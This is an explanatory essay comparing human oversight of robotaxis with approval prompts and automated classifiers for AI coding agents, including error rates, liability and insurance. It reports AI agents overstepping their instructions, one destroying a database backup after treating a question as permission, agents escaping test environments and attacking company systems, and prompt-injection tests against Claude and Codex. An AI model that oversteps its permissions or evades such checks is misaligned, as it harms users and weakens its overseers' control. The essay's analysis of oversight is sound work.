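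Anthropic's engineers published error rates for the check in March, after running it on 10,000 real actions by agents working for the company's staff. A fast first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower second stage, which reconsidered only the flagged ones, cut that to 0.4%. The complete check also missed 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had overstepped, though with so few cases the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. Anthropic has since strengthened the check, which blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in a later experiment with 1,053 paid testers.

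In most of the misses the engineers examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Someone who tells an agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The Cursor user lost a database backup because an agent made the same mistake and treated a question as permission. Any replacement for the human approver therefore still has the difficult task of working out what the human would have said.

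The check's rules have also changed since March. At that time, the default rules stopped Claude from sending changes straight to a project's main branch, the shared version that everyone works from. According to the current documentation, Claude can now do this by default, unless the changes break another rule or the project's own protections block them. Anthropic has tightened other rules, such as the one against sharing a link that itself contains private data. Counting the actions a human approves would not reveal any of these changes.

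Anthropic has both loosened and tightened controls on unattended runs, in which a script starts Claude and no one is there to answer a prompt. In March, it said that repeated blocks would end such a run. Now Claude keeps working, though the blocked actions still do not happen. But recent versions start these runs in Manual mode unless someone has chosen otherwise. With nobody to ask, Claude then refuses any action that needs approval and has not been approved in advance.

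### Many users had already stopped approving

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the study that Digital Watch summarised, dates from when Claude Code still asked for approval by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions. A turn runs from the user's instruction until Claude stops.

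Anthropic takes the rise in automatic approval as a sign that trust builds gradually. Part of the rise may instead reflect differences between users. The figures cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and the study came out on 18 February, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who use a coding agent that heavily may have been more willing to turn off the prompts from the start.

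The interruption rate is a weaker measure of safety than it appears. Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users had what they needed or wanted to do the next step themselves. Most of these interruptions are not equivalent to a robotaxi's safety driver preventing a crash.

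Claude also stopped on its own to ask for clarification, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it asked more often than people interrupted it. These questions resemble a robotaxi's requests for help. Anthropic recommends that developers train models to ask them, and rightly treats this as a safety property. But according to its documentation, auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions. A user who switches from Manual to auto mode may lose some useful questions along with the tedious ones.

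By June 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions began with approval prompts switched off. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point used that setting or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. Nearly half of active terminal users had written a rule letting certain commands run without approval, and almost all of these users had rules broad enough to allow nearly any command.

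The new default did not automatically apply to users who had saved a preference for no prompts, although Anthropic might ask them once to switch. Users can also still start a session with every check off. The change mattered most to people who had never chosen a mode. Some of them lost a human check, but others gained an automated one, because auto mode sets aside the broadest standing rules and sends the commands they covered to the classifier.

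In March Anthropic said that auto mode was mainly for people who would otherwise skip permissions, and that it was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviewed every action. Five months later auto mode became the default for careful reviewers too, unless they had saved another choice. By then Anthropic had evidence that most users were not reviewing carefully. That is a good reason to change the default for most users, but it doesn't show that the careful minority is better off with auto mode.

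### Codex, and agents that act on the web

OpenAI made a similar change to Codex, its coding agent, a month after Anthropic's preview. Codex normally works in a *sandbox*, a restricted area where it can edit files and run commands freely, and asks the user before doing anything outside it. With *Auto-review*, the sandbox limits stay the same, but a second agent answers those requests in place of the user.

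*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of replacing user approval with a reviewing agent, using 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use of Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and stopped to ask the user after the other three. A user therefore answered three requests instead of the 720 that manual mode would have required.

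The sandbox kept about 93% of actions from needing any decision. It applies fixed rules, whereas the reviewing agent has to use judgement. In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee of security.

OpenAI was slower to change the default. In June, Codex still sent every request to leave the sandbox to the user unless someone had turned on Auto-review, according to *The End of Code Review?* (2026). Inside OpenAI, Auto-review already accounted for most use of the Codex desktop app in April, measured by the amount of text processed. Whatever the setting, only the user can grant additional permissions that Codex requests while it is running, according to *Codex CLI Guardian Approval* (2026).

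Some agents that shop, book or write emails have fewer approval steps than coding agents, even though their actions are harder to reverse. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) rates 30 agents on a five-level scale like the one Feng and colleagues proposed. Ordinary chat assistants, which wait for the user after each reply, are at Levels 1 to 3, while agents that operate a web browser are at Levels 4 and 5. Two of the browser agents, Perplexity's Comet and the one made by Browser Use, gave the user no way to take part once a task had begun. These two had no approval step during the task to withdraw, unlike a robotaxi, which starts with a safety driver and loses one later.

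Organisations and the developers of outside tools can also decide when an agent needs a user's approval. An organisation can set some of Claude's connectors, which link it to outside services, to ask every time. The developer of an outside tool can mark it as needing the user's own answer. Auto mode passes both kinds of request directly to the user, so a payment service, for example, could require confirmation even where Anthropic's default would let the classifier decide.

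Covering the most serious actions might not take many approval prompts. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that outside developers had built on Claude, Anthropic's usage study estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, such as emailing a customer. If that is roughly right, an agent that asked for approval only before irreversible actions would ask less than once per hundred actions. But Claude made these estimates from limited context, and half of the actions were in software engineering. The share could be much higher for an agent whose job is to send emails.

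### Is human approval supposed to be temporary?

Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI want agents like Codex to earn the same permissions as employees, but say that this is not yet justified. They place it in the "far future", then add in a footnote that this may mean late 2026. They also say that Auto-review, the automated replacement for human approval, may not be the final arrangement. Employee-level permissions would still leave some checks in place, since most companies have a second person review employees' code and few let new recruits spend without limit.

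Anthropic argues in its usage study that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, and calls the gap a "deployment overhang". Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic infers that existing models could already handle more autonomy. This is weak evidence by itself, because people can let an agent work for longer than its abilities justify. Anthropic's internal figures are more persuasive. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

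In the same study, Anthropic advises policymakers not to require human approval of every action, because it expects such a rule to cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It wants them to ask instead whether people can monitor an agent effectively and step in when it matters. In Koopman's scheme, monitoring and stepping in are the supervisor's role.

Anthropic also says a human should still review individual actions in some cases. In March it said that auto mode was no substitute for careful review on high-stakes infrastructure, and in August, when it made auto mode the default, it repeated the advice for changes to systems that customers depend on. Users can ignore this advice, but the classifier is designed never to approve sending code or passwords to outsiders. A user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

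Software companies are therefore treating only some human approval as temporary. They are phasing out prompts for each action, but Anthropic's announcements of auto mode set no end date for Manual mode, and both Anthropic and OpenAI leave some decisions to the user. Their reasoning also differs from that of the robot makers. Aurora argued that its trucks were safe enough without an observer, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI argue largely that users approve things without reading them, or switch the prompts off, and that an automated check does better. That argument can hold even if the agent itself is no more trustworthy than before.

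A research agent described in *Hedwig* (2026) comes closer to treating approval as a temporary stage that ends once trust is established. It asks for approval less often as a user's record of approvals grows. In a test with an imaginary user who had approved 95% of requests, the agent inferred that the user wanted fewer interruptions and stopped asking about low-risk plans. It still asked about plans that touched security-sensitive files, however often the user had said yes.

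A high approval rate can mean opposite things. Hedwig's designers treat a rate of 95% as a sign that the user is comfortable with less checking, while Anthropic treats a rate of 97% among its own customers as a sign that many have stopped reading. An agent that counts only approvals can't distinguish a satisfied user from an inattentive one, and would withdraw the human check in both cases. Developers would need to know whether the user rejects bad requests to tell the two apart.

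### What the user still does

Auto mode gives users more to do before and after the work and less during it. They first set boundaries, much as a robotaxi company defines an operating domain. A user can tell Claude not to upload anything until they have reviewed it, and the classifier will treat that as a reason to block uploads. But in a long session Claude Code condenses the earlier conversation to save space, and the instruction may be lost. Anthropic therefore recommends a written rule for anything that must never happen, and Ganglani gives teams the same advice.

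Permission given in conversation applies more narrowly than a boundary. To clear a block, the user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as which branch Claude may overwrite, and the approval normally covers one action. This is stricter than clicking yes at a prompt, and it may lead people to think harder about the few actions they approve.

Users can also ask for a plan before Claude edits anything. They reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections are probably about taste or design rather than danger, but they show that people are reading the plans. A plan lets users judge the purpose of the work, which is hard to see from a single command. When a plan is ready, the first option Claude Code offers is to approve it and continue in auto mode. Users can then consider one plan carefully instead of quickly answering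 dozens of permission requests, but a plan cannot list every command Claude will need.

The last job is to review the agent's finished work. Nuro, which keeps remote assistants for its cars, runs research agents overnight in auto mode, and their proposed code changes are ready for engineers in the morning. Adobe's engineers likewise receive finished changes to the company's pricing and promotional pages, which it publishes in more than 90 countries. A proposed change can wait until someone has time to read it, unlike a request from a car in traffic, which needs an answer in seconds. Reviewing work afterward can therefore reasonably replace many permission prompts, but it can't undo a message the agent has already sent or restore a file it has destroyed.

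Some of auto mode's default rules protect this final review. The classifier blocks Claude from approving its own code changes and from merging changes that no human has approved. But Claude may now push changes directly to a project's main branch, so a team that relies on reviewing everything first has to lock that branch itself.

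## What do companies gain by removing the human, and what holds them back?

A safety driver and a permission prompt both take up a person's time while a machine works. How much a company saves by removing that person depends on how many machines the person was covering. For driverless cars, most of the saving comes long before the company removes the last human.

### Dividing a wage by the number of machines

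In the simplest model, the labor cost of running a machine for an hour is the hourly wage divided by the number of machines one person covers. The table uses a wage of $30.

| Vehicles per person | Human cost per vehicle-hour | Saving over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30.00 | |
| 2 | $15.00 | $15.00 |
| 10 | $3.00 | $12.00 |
| 43 (roughly Waymo's ratio) | $0.70 | $2.30 |
| 100 | $0.30 | $0.40 |
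| No human | $0 | $0.30 |

Having each person oversee two vehicles instead of one saves as much in wages as all later staff reductions combined. If Waymo's 3,000 cars each carried a safety driver paid $30 an hour, the drivers would cost $90,000 an hour, while 70 remote assistants at the same wage cost $2,100. Waymo also reported more than 400,000 paid trips a week in its letter to Senator Markey, so the assistants' wages come to about 88 cents a trip. A company would save little by dismissing them, and one stranded car could easily cost it more in towing and lost fares than a day of remote assistance for that car.

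The model leaves out many costs. Keeping 70 seats filled day and night takes nearly 300 people on 40-hour weeks, and the company has to train and supervise them all and give them breaks. Motional's training takes about 60 days, and May Mobility gives its staff a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. Mechanics, cleaners and other staff add much more. But the assistants in the Philippines probably earn well below $30 an hour.

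The ratio of 43 applies to an ordinary day and doesn't account for peaks in demand. If Waymo kept three times as many assistants on duty in case of another power cut, the cost would rise to $2.10 per vehicle-hour, adding about $1.76 to each trip, but this would still be far cheaper than a driver.

### What a permission prompt costs

If a programmer gets 100 permission prompts a day and takes 20 seconds to answer each, the total is about 33 minutes. The figure of 100 is reasonable, since Anthropic says that with prompts, developers have to make "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions daily. The 20 seconds is a guess. Someone who clicks yes without reading might need only three seconds per prompt, or five minutes a day.

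The agent's waiting time can be much longer, because the programmer is often looking at something else. If the programmer takes two minutes to notice each prompt, the agent is idle for another three hours and 20 minutes.

Prompts also limit how many agents one person can cover, so the wage calculation applies here too. At 33 minutes per agent, someone who did nothing else for eight hours could answer prompts from 14 agents. If each agent asked only three times a day, the same person could in principle cover 480.

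Robotaxis lose little time waiting for human help because an assistant is always on duty. A programmer who leaves an agent running overnight has usually gone to bed, so one approval prompt at 1 am can hold up the work until 8 am, a longer delay than all of the previous day's prompts combined. Software companies therefore have a reason to remove even rare approvals, while robotaxi companies have little to gain by removing their assistants. Developers can reduce the delay by having the agent postpone the risky action and do something else, but this only helps when the rest of the task doesn't depend on that action.

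Anthropic reports that auto mode users among its Team and Enterprise customers ship about 25% more code changes. The 33 minutes spent clicking is 7% of an eight-hour day, so most of a gain that large would have to come from agents no longer waiting for approval.

Some of the difference may also come from who chose auto mode. When Anthropic published the figure, users still had to turn the setting on, and those who did may already have been the most productive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they produced 12 changes a week before switching while their colleagues produced ten. If auto mode raised their output by 4%, they would produce about 12.5, and a comparison with their colleagues would show a 25% difference.

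Anthropic doesn't say whether it compared these users' output with other people's or with their own earlier output. The second method would be better, though it could still mislead if people turn on auto mode just as they start a busy project. Either way, a count of changes doesn't measure their size or how many need repair later.

The change of default allowed a better test. Team customers switched in August and Enterprise customers some weeks later, mostly without choosing to, so Anthropic could compare how each group's output changed in the weeks between.

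### Autonomy as a selling point

Companies also compete over whose agent is safest to leave unattended. For its August announcement, Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex against instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. The testers ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against Codex with Auto-review. Anthropic noted that OpenAI had since updated Auto-review, so the gap may have changed. But this competition still puts pressure on any company whose agent stops to ask for approval.

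In the same announcement, Anthropic stopped charging most subscribers for the extra computing that the automated check uses. It also promoted auto mode as a way to leave models such as Claude Opus 5 running for hours. A customer who pays by usage will buy more computing if the agent works all night, so Anthropic has a commercial interest in removing pauses. Anthropic doesn't give this as a reason, and some customers also want fewer pauses. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because its engineers were bypassing permission checks altogether to avoid the prompts.

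Robot makers also have to impress investors. Aurora's co-founder Sterling Anderson promised in a podcast that there would be "nobody in the truck". The 2025 Irish Times column *Why driverless vehicles just can’t quit humans* points out that the investment case for driverless trucks weakens if the company must pay someone to sit in each one, which is the case in the $30 row of the table.

Claiming full autonomy may be worth money to a company even when the human costs almost nothing. In *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, Koopman imagines a trolley company whose leaders decide that only the words "Fully Autonomous" will raise their next billion dollars. They leave the technology unchanged and rename the remote operators "remote assistants".

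### Koopman on drivers who become "assistants"

Koopman reaches that point in small steps. At first, a driver sits in a streetcar and only has to stop and go at traffic lights. If the driver accelerates through a red light and hits someone, the driver is responsible. Koopman then moves the driver to a remote office and replaces the pedals with two buttons. Next, software takes over when the colour of the light is clear, and the human decides only the uncertain cases. Later, the "go" button becomes one input among many to a machine-learning system, though pressing it still reliably sends the vehicle through the junction. Finally, the person gets a new job title. Koopman finds no step at which the person stopped being responsible for a wrong answer.

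The title could matter in court. Someone injured by a careless driver can sue for negligence and draw the driver's employer into the case. If no person was driving, the victim has to argue that the vehicle was a defective product. Koopman, who is not a lawyer, says such cases are expensive, difficult and more likely to fail. The company keeps the human's help, but the human's mistakes count as the machine's. Koopman says the story isn't an exact history of any company, but he gives a real example of the last step. In January 2024 a Waymo car ran a red light after a remote worker gave it a wrong command. A moped rider lost control and fell, apparently in reaction, though no injuries were reported.

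The companies reply that their assistants do not drive, because the car stays in control and can reject their advice. In 2025 Waymo had the certification company TÜV SÜD audit whether its assistants' work met the industry's definition of remote assistance rather than remote driving. Motional told Markey that its remote staff had never caused or contributed to a crash or near miss.

This reply is convincing for some requests. When an assistant suggests a path around an obstacle, the car can check it against its own sensors. Waymo has published a video of a car holding back from a suggested path because a cyclist was coming. The reply is much weaker when the car requests help because its sensors can't reliably identify the colour of a traffic light. The audit does not settle the matter either, because Koopman objects to the definition itself.

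Waymo also told The Irish Times' columnist that after a collision it would be responsible for "the liability imposed on it by law", which leaves open what the law imposes when an assistant gives a bad answer. The columnist learned that an IT company, Cognizant, employed Waymo's response team, so a victim might have to establish which company is responsible for the worker. Koopman has identified a real advantage for the companies, though "laundering" may be too strong a word, because a victim can still bring a product claim and a court might find an assistant negligent whatever their job title.

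If courts held remote assistants to a duty of care, every answer would carry some risk of a lawsuit, and human backup would cost more than 70 cents an hour. Companies might respond by training assistants better. They might also program their cars to send fewer requests for help, which could reduce safety.

### Who pays when the user clicked yes

A robotaxi company benefits if its remote worker is not responsible, while a developer of software agents benefits if its customer is responsible. Each approved permission prompt records that the customer allowed the action. *Insuring the AI age* (Lior and Madhok, 2025) cites the term "liability sponge" for a human in the loop who absorbs the blame but can do little to prevent harm. A tired user answering the eightieth prompt of the day nearly fits that description.

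By removing the prompt, the developer therefore loses a possible defence. In auto mode, the developer's classifier lets the action through, so the customer has a better argument that the product failed. The developer can still reply that the customer chose the mode, wrote the rules or gave the agent too much access. Rosanes (2026), in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, says that *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which insures AI agents, predicts this kind of dispute. The two sides would then argue about the customer's settings instead of a user's click on an approval prompt. An administrator may have chosen those settings months earlier, or they may be defaults that nobody chose.

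An outsider who is harmed has less reason to care who approved what. Chubb's *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI* warns businesses that others may hold them responsible for an AI system's output because they authorised the system and relied on it, even if its vendor was partly at fault. For example, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger misinformed by its chatbot. The business that uses an agent will probably often pay first and then try to recover the money from the developer, and whether it succeeds will depend largely on their contract.

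The law is less clear when an agent takes steps that nobody specifically approved. Morgan Lewis' *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026) notes that it may be uncertain whether the customer authorised those steps and who should bear the loss. A bioethicist writing in Undark (2026) argues against giving AI systems any legal personhood, because people could then escape blame by saying that the agent did it. The bioethicist calls this "responsibility laundering". The term is close to Koopman's phrase, but Koopman is worried about companies whose machines have humans behind them.

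### Do insurers demand human approval?

Insurers could force companies to keep human approval by refusing to cover agents that act without it. They seem to prefer human approval, but there is little evidence so far that they require it for ordinary agent work.

Lior and Madhok write that underwriters, who decide what an insurer will cover and at what price, generally favour a human in the loop for critical decisions. Insurers may make human review of high-stakes outputs a condition of cover, so a customer who skips it could lose that cover. Some will insure a fully autonomous system, but often with lower limits or strict conditions. Insurers favour human involvement partly because a mistake then looks like human error, which ordinary policies readily cover. An insurer might therefore favour an approval step even if the person catches few mistakes, because the loss is easier to classify.

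More specific requirements mostly leave room for an automated check. Insurance Business' *How agentic AI raises fresh underwriting challenges in cyber insurance* reports that insurers look at whether safeguards are in place before an agent can delete data or change systems, and a classifier might qualify as one. AIUC's standard for agents requires an alerting system that flags high-risk outputs for human review, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, but the agent may not have to wait for that review. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC does list human-approval points among the evidence a financial institution might assemble for a high-risk use.

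Payments are where insurers come closest to requiring human approval. Chubb advises businesses to ask whether their underwriter expects dual approval or call-backs for payments, and whether these controls will be warranties, which are promises a customer must keep to stay covered. Chubb's concern is criminals who imitate executives' voices, but a business that had made such a promise would also have to think carefully before letting an agent pay invoices alone.

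Other insurers are limiting what they cover, whether or not a human is involved. In January 2026 the organisation that drafts standard American liability policies introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that one excludes injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. Because this exclusion depends on whether the AI gave rise to the harm, a user's approval would not obviously restore the cover.

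Cyber insurers have been more accommodating. Carrier Management (2026) reports that most are clarifying how their existing policy wording applies to AI. Some are discussing exclusions, however, which might cover cases where an agent works as designed but makes a costly decision. A company without insurance for such decisions would have a good reason to keep a human approving the expensive ones.

For now, insurance probably has little effect on whether companies keep human approval. The AIUC report estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents comes from conventional policies not written for agents. AIUC sells insurance for agents, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But if the estimate is roughly right, most customers pay the same premium whether or not a human approves their agents' actions.

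### Suppliers, customers and accidents

A business partner can ask for a human without waiting for a court or an insurer. PACCAR asked Aurora to put an observer back in the driver's seat, and Aurora did. Large software customers have some of the same power. Anthropic, for example, gave its Enterprise customers extra time to review auto mode before it became their default.

That concession gave administrators notice and control, which is different from a demand that humans keep approving actions. Garner Health's administrators used their control to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees. Anthropic chose satisfied customers for its announcement, and a bank or hospital might decide differently. Still, there is better evidence in 2026 that business customers are removing approval steps than that they are insisting on them.

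The fear of a serious accident has restrained robotaxi companies more. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged the person along the road while trying to pull over. Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* describes how the robotaxi had sent a crash alert to its remote staff but did not wait for a reply. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and General Motors, its owner, gave up the robotaxi business the following year. The wages of remote staff are trivial compared with a loss on that scale.

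Coding agents have had no equivalent so far. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and attacked companies' systems without direct human instruction, according to Carrier Management. Nobody reported any damage, and Anthropic extended auto mode to its Enterprise customers in September. These failures happened in testing, so they are weak evidence of how customers would react to a disaster in ordinary use. But a coding agent's mistakes usually hurt the customer running it, often in private, and no state agency can suspend its permit.

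## Did the human check work while it was in place?

Companies that remove a human often argue that the human was adding little. If they are right, removal barely reduces safety. For robots, most of the public evidence comes from accident investigations, which explain why a check failed on one occasion but not how often it worked. For coding agents, there are now experiments, the largest of which had more than a thousand participants.

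### The safety driver in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car with a safety driver in the driver's seat hit and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the source of the times below.

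| Seconds before impact | The car's software | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects something, but never identifies it as a pedestrian | Has just looked down towards a phone |
| 3.9 | Keeps changing its classification | Still looking down, as the pedestrian comes into normal view |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision, and holds back from braking for one second | Still looking down |
| 1.0 | Still holding back | Looks up |
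| 0.02 | Has not braked hard | Starts to steer |

The safety driver was streaming a television show and had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting and still prevent the crash. It named the driver's distraction as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber for choices that had weakened the human check.

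Uber's test cars originally carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. In the autumn of 2017 Uber gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. A new tablet made the recording easier, but the driver now had to look away from the road to use it, and no colleague was there to object if the driver picked up a phone. Uber had cameras pointing at its drivers, but supervisors said they rarely watched the videos. When they did, usually after someone reported a problem, they often found one. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 drivers who had broken the rule against using phones.

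Uber also relied more on the driver by limiting automatic braking. In an emergency, its software waited a second before braking hard, in case the alarm was false, and left the driver to take over if it was real. The company had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its software was driving, because the two radar systems could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that braking system avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of the crash and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

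The Tempe crash suggests that a company can keep a human in the seat while removing most of what makes the human effective. It is poor evidence that human backup is useless, since an attentive driver would probably have prevented the death. Safety drivers did sometimes succeed. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars, and in one of them the driver took control to avoid a head-on collision. Interventions that prevent any crash at all are much less likely to appear in a public report.

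When Uber resumed testing that December, it improved both the human check and the automation. It put two people in each car again, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, and installed a camera that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. It also let the software brake hard in an emergency. According to Uber's own simulation, the newer software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact, with no help from the driver.

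### Why people miss rare problems

The NTSB calls what happened to the Tempe driver *automation complacency*, meaning that people monitor a system less well because it usually works. Researchers have found it in air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. People detect failures less well when failures are rare, so supervision tends to get worse as the system improves. Each uneventful trip makes it seem safer to look away, and the driver had completed that test route 73 times with the software in control.

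A permission prompt has the same problem, even though it interrupts the user. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and a programmer takes 20 seconds to read each request properly. On average, the programmer will read requests for about five and a half hours to find one dangerous command. If the agent improves until only one command in 10,000 is dangerous, that will take about 55 hours. A colleague who approves every request will be right at least 99.9% of the time and finish sooner. Most users would learn of a mistaken approval only after something broke, if at all.

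Some users describe their choice to stop checking AI output as sensible. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One, who had checked the system's work at first and later stopped, said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others noticed that they had stopped checking only after something went wrong, such as an AI citing an article that did not exist.

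Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former Navy pilot, has studied people who operate military drones. *Driving drones can be a drag* (Chu, 2012) reports that their shifts could last up to 12 hours, most of which they spent watching and waiting. But they could be overwhelmed when many drones needed attention at once. Axios' *Future of Mobility* (2026) summarises Cummings's view that robotaxi companies are repeating many of the military's early mistakes. Giving each operator more vehicles reduces boredom but makes the overload worse, as Waymo's backlog in San Francisco showed.

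Cummings's other lessons concern mistakes that people make even when they are paying attention. In one case, confusing controls led drone operators to shut down an engine when they meant to launch a missile. In another, a Waymo assistant told a car to turn left at a light that looked yellow on the video feed but had already turned red. The assistant may have judged the video correctly, but the video was out of date. The military improved its training after it learned what skills remote operators needed, but no regulation sets qualifications for people who assist self-driving cars.

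### A wrong answer about a school bus

A remote assistant should have an easier job than a safety driver, because the car identifies where the difficulty is. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes a case in which that help was not enough.

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, who answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. If the car had waited until the bus left, it would have obeyed the law.

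Senator Markey's office asked whether the assistant had a US driver's licence and whether the video was out of date. Neither explanation looks very likely. The assistant was in Michigan, and the Waymo staff who may hold only a foreign licence work overseas. Waymo reports an average delay of 150 milliseconds for its American staff, and the bus was stopped long enough for four other vehicles to pass before the assistant replied. The assistant may have had a poor view or answered in a hurry, but the NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

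The error does not show that Waymo's cars would handle school buses better alone. By early December 2025, the Austin school district had documented 19 illegal passes by Waymo vehicles, according to Michigan Public (2025). Waymo responded by recalling the software in 3,067 vehicles before the January case happened. Five other vehicles also passed the same bus, so the offence is not limited to robots or their assistants.

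Waymo has not published how often assistants get this question right. It could require two assistants to answer "no" before a car passes a possible school bus, since a mistaken "no" can send the car past children, while a mistaken "yes" only delays it. If each assistant was wrong once in 100 times and their errors were independent, both would be wrong once in 10,000. The real gain would be smaller, because two people looking at the same bad picture tend to make the same mistake.

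### A dangerous command and 1,053 testers

Anthropic has directly measured how well the human check works for software. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers to work in a purpose-built environment. They knew they were in a coding study, but not which aspect of their behaviour was of interest. Once in each session, the text of a permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

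The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, tested on the same commands, blocked 937, or 89.0%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and that the testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. It follows by subtraction that the testers and auto mode both blocked 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
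|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a "no" from either the tester or auto mode were enough to stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. That is about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone and 76 points more than the tester alone.

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. At their overall rate of 13.6%, they would have caught about 16. They caught 5% of the commands that auto mode missed and 15% of the ones it blocked, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to catch too, which made the testers less useful as a second check.

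The order of the checks also matters, because the 89.6% figure assumes that nobody can overrule a refusal. If auto mode had referred every command it would have blocked to the tester for a final decision, and the testers had answered as they did in the experiment, only 137 commands (13%) would have been stopped. People would probably take more care over a command that came with a warning, but giving them the final decision can still make a good automated check less effective.

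The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Some of that drop may come from differences between testers, since people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Fatigue also cannot fully explain the failures, because testers let through about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. A rest break every 20 prompts would therefore have left most of the problem in place.

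These numbers may not apply directly to working programmers, because the testers didn't own the code and had no files or customers to lose. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic had a product to promote, and its classifier was built to block commands of this kind. A reviewer who blocked every command would score 100%, and the published account doesn't include how many harmless commands each side blocked during the study.

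Auto mode would still catch more dangerous commands than an ordinary user even if the experiment greatly underestimated real users. If they were five times as good as the testers, they would catch 68% of dangerous commands, compared with 89% for auto mode. A smaller error could overturn the conclusion that a human adds almost nothing to auto mode. If careful users working on their own code caught half of the commands that auto mode missed, the combined rate would be 94.5%, and half as many dangerous commands would get through. The experiment did not measure how many users would catch that many.

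It also measured people doing a job that almost nobody could do well. They had to spot one bad command among dozens of routine ones, without warning, while trying to finish another task. The result is a strong argument against giving people that job, but a weaker one against human approval in general.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two modes in actual use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model then gave each session two scores from 0 to 10, one for the severity of any harm and one for how explicitly the user had requested the action. On the severity scale, 0 meant something like overwriting a scratch file and 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

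Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of severity 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap also appeared at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

This evidence adds to the experiment because, unlike its participants, these people were doing real work and had something to lose. But both percentages are shares of *flagged* sessions, which makes them hard to compare. If each mode had 10,000 sessions, six of them seriously harmful, the two modes would be equally safe. Yet if the safety systems flagged 100 of the manual sessions and 250 of the auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6% and 2.4%.

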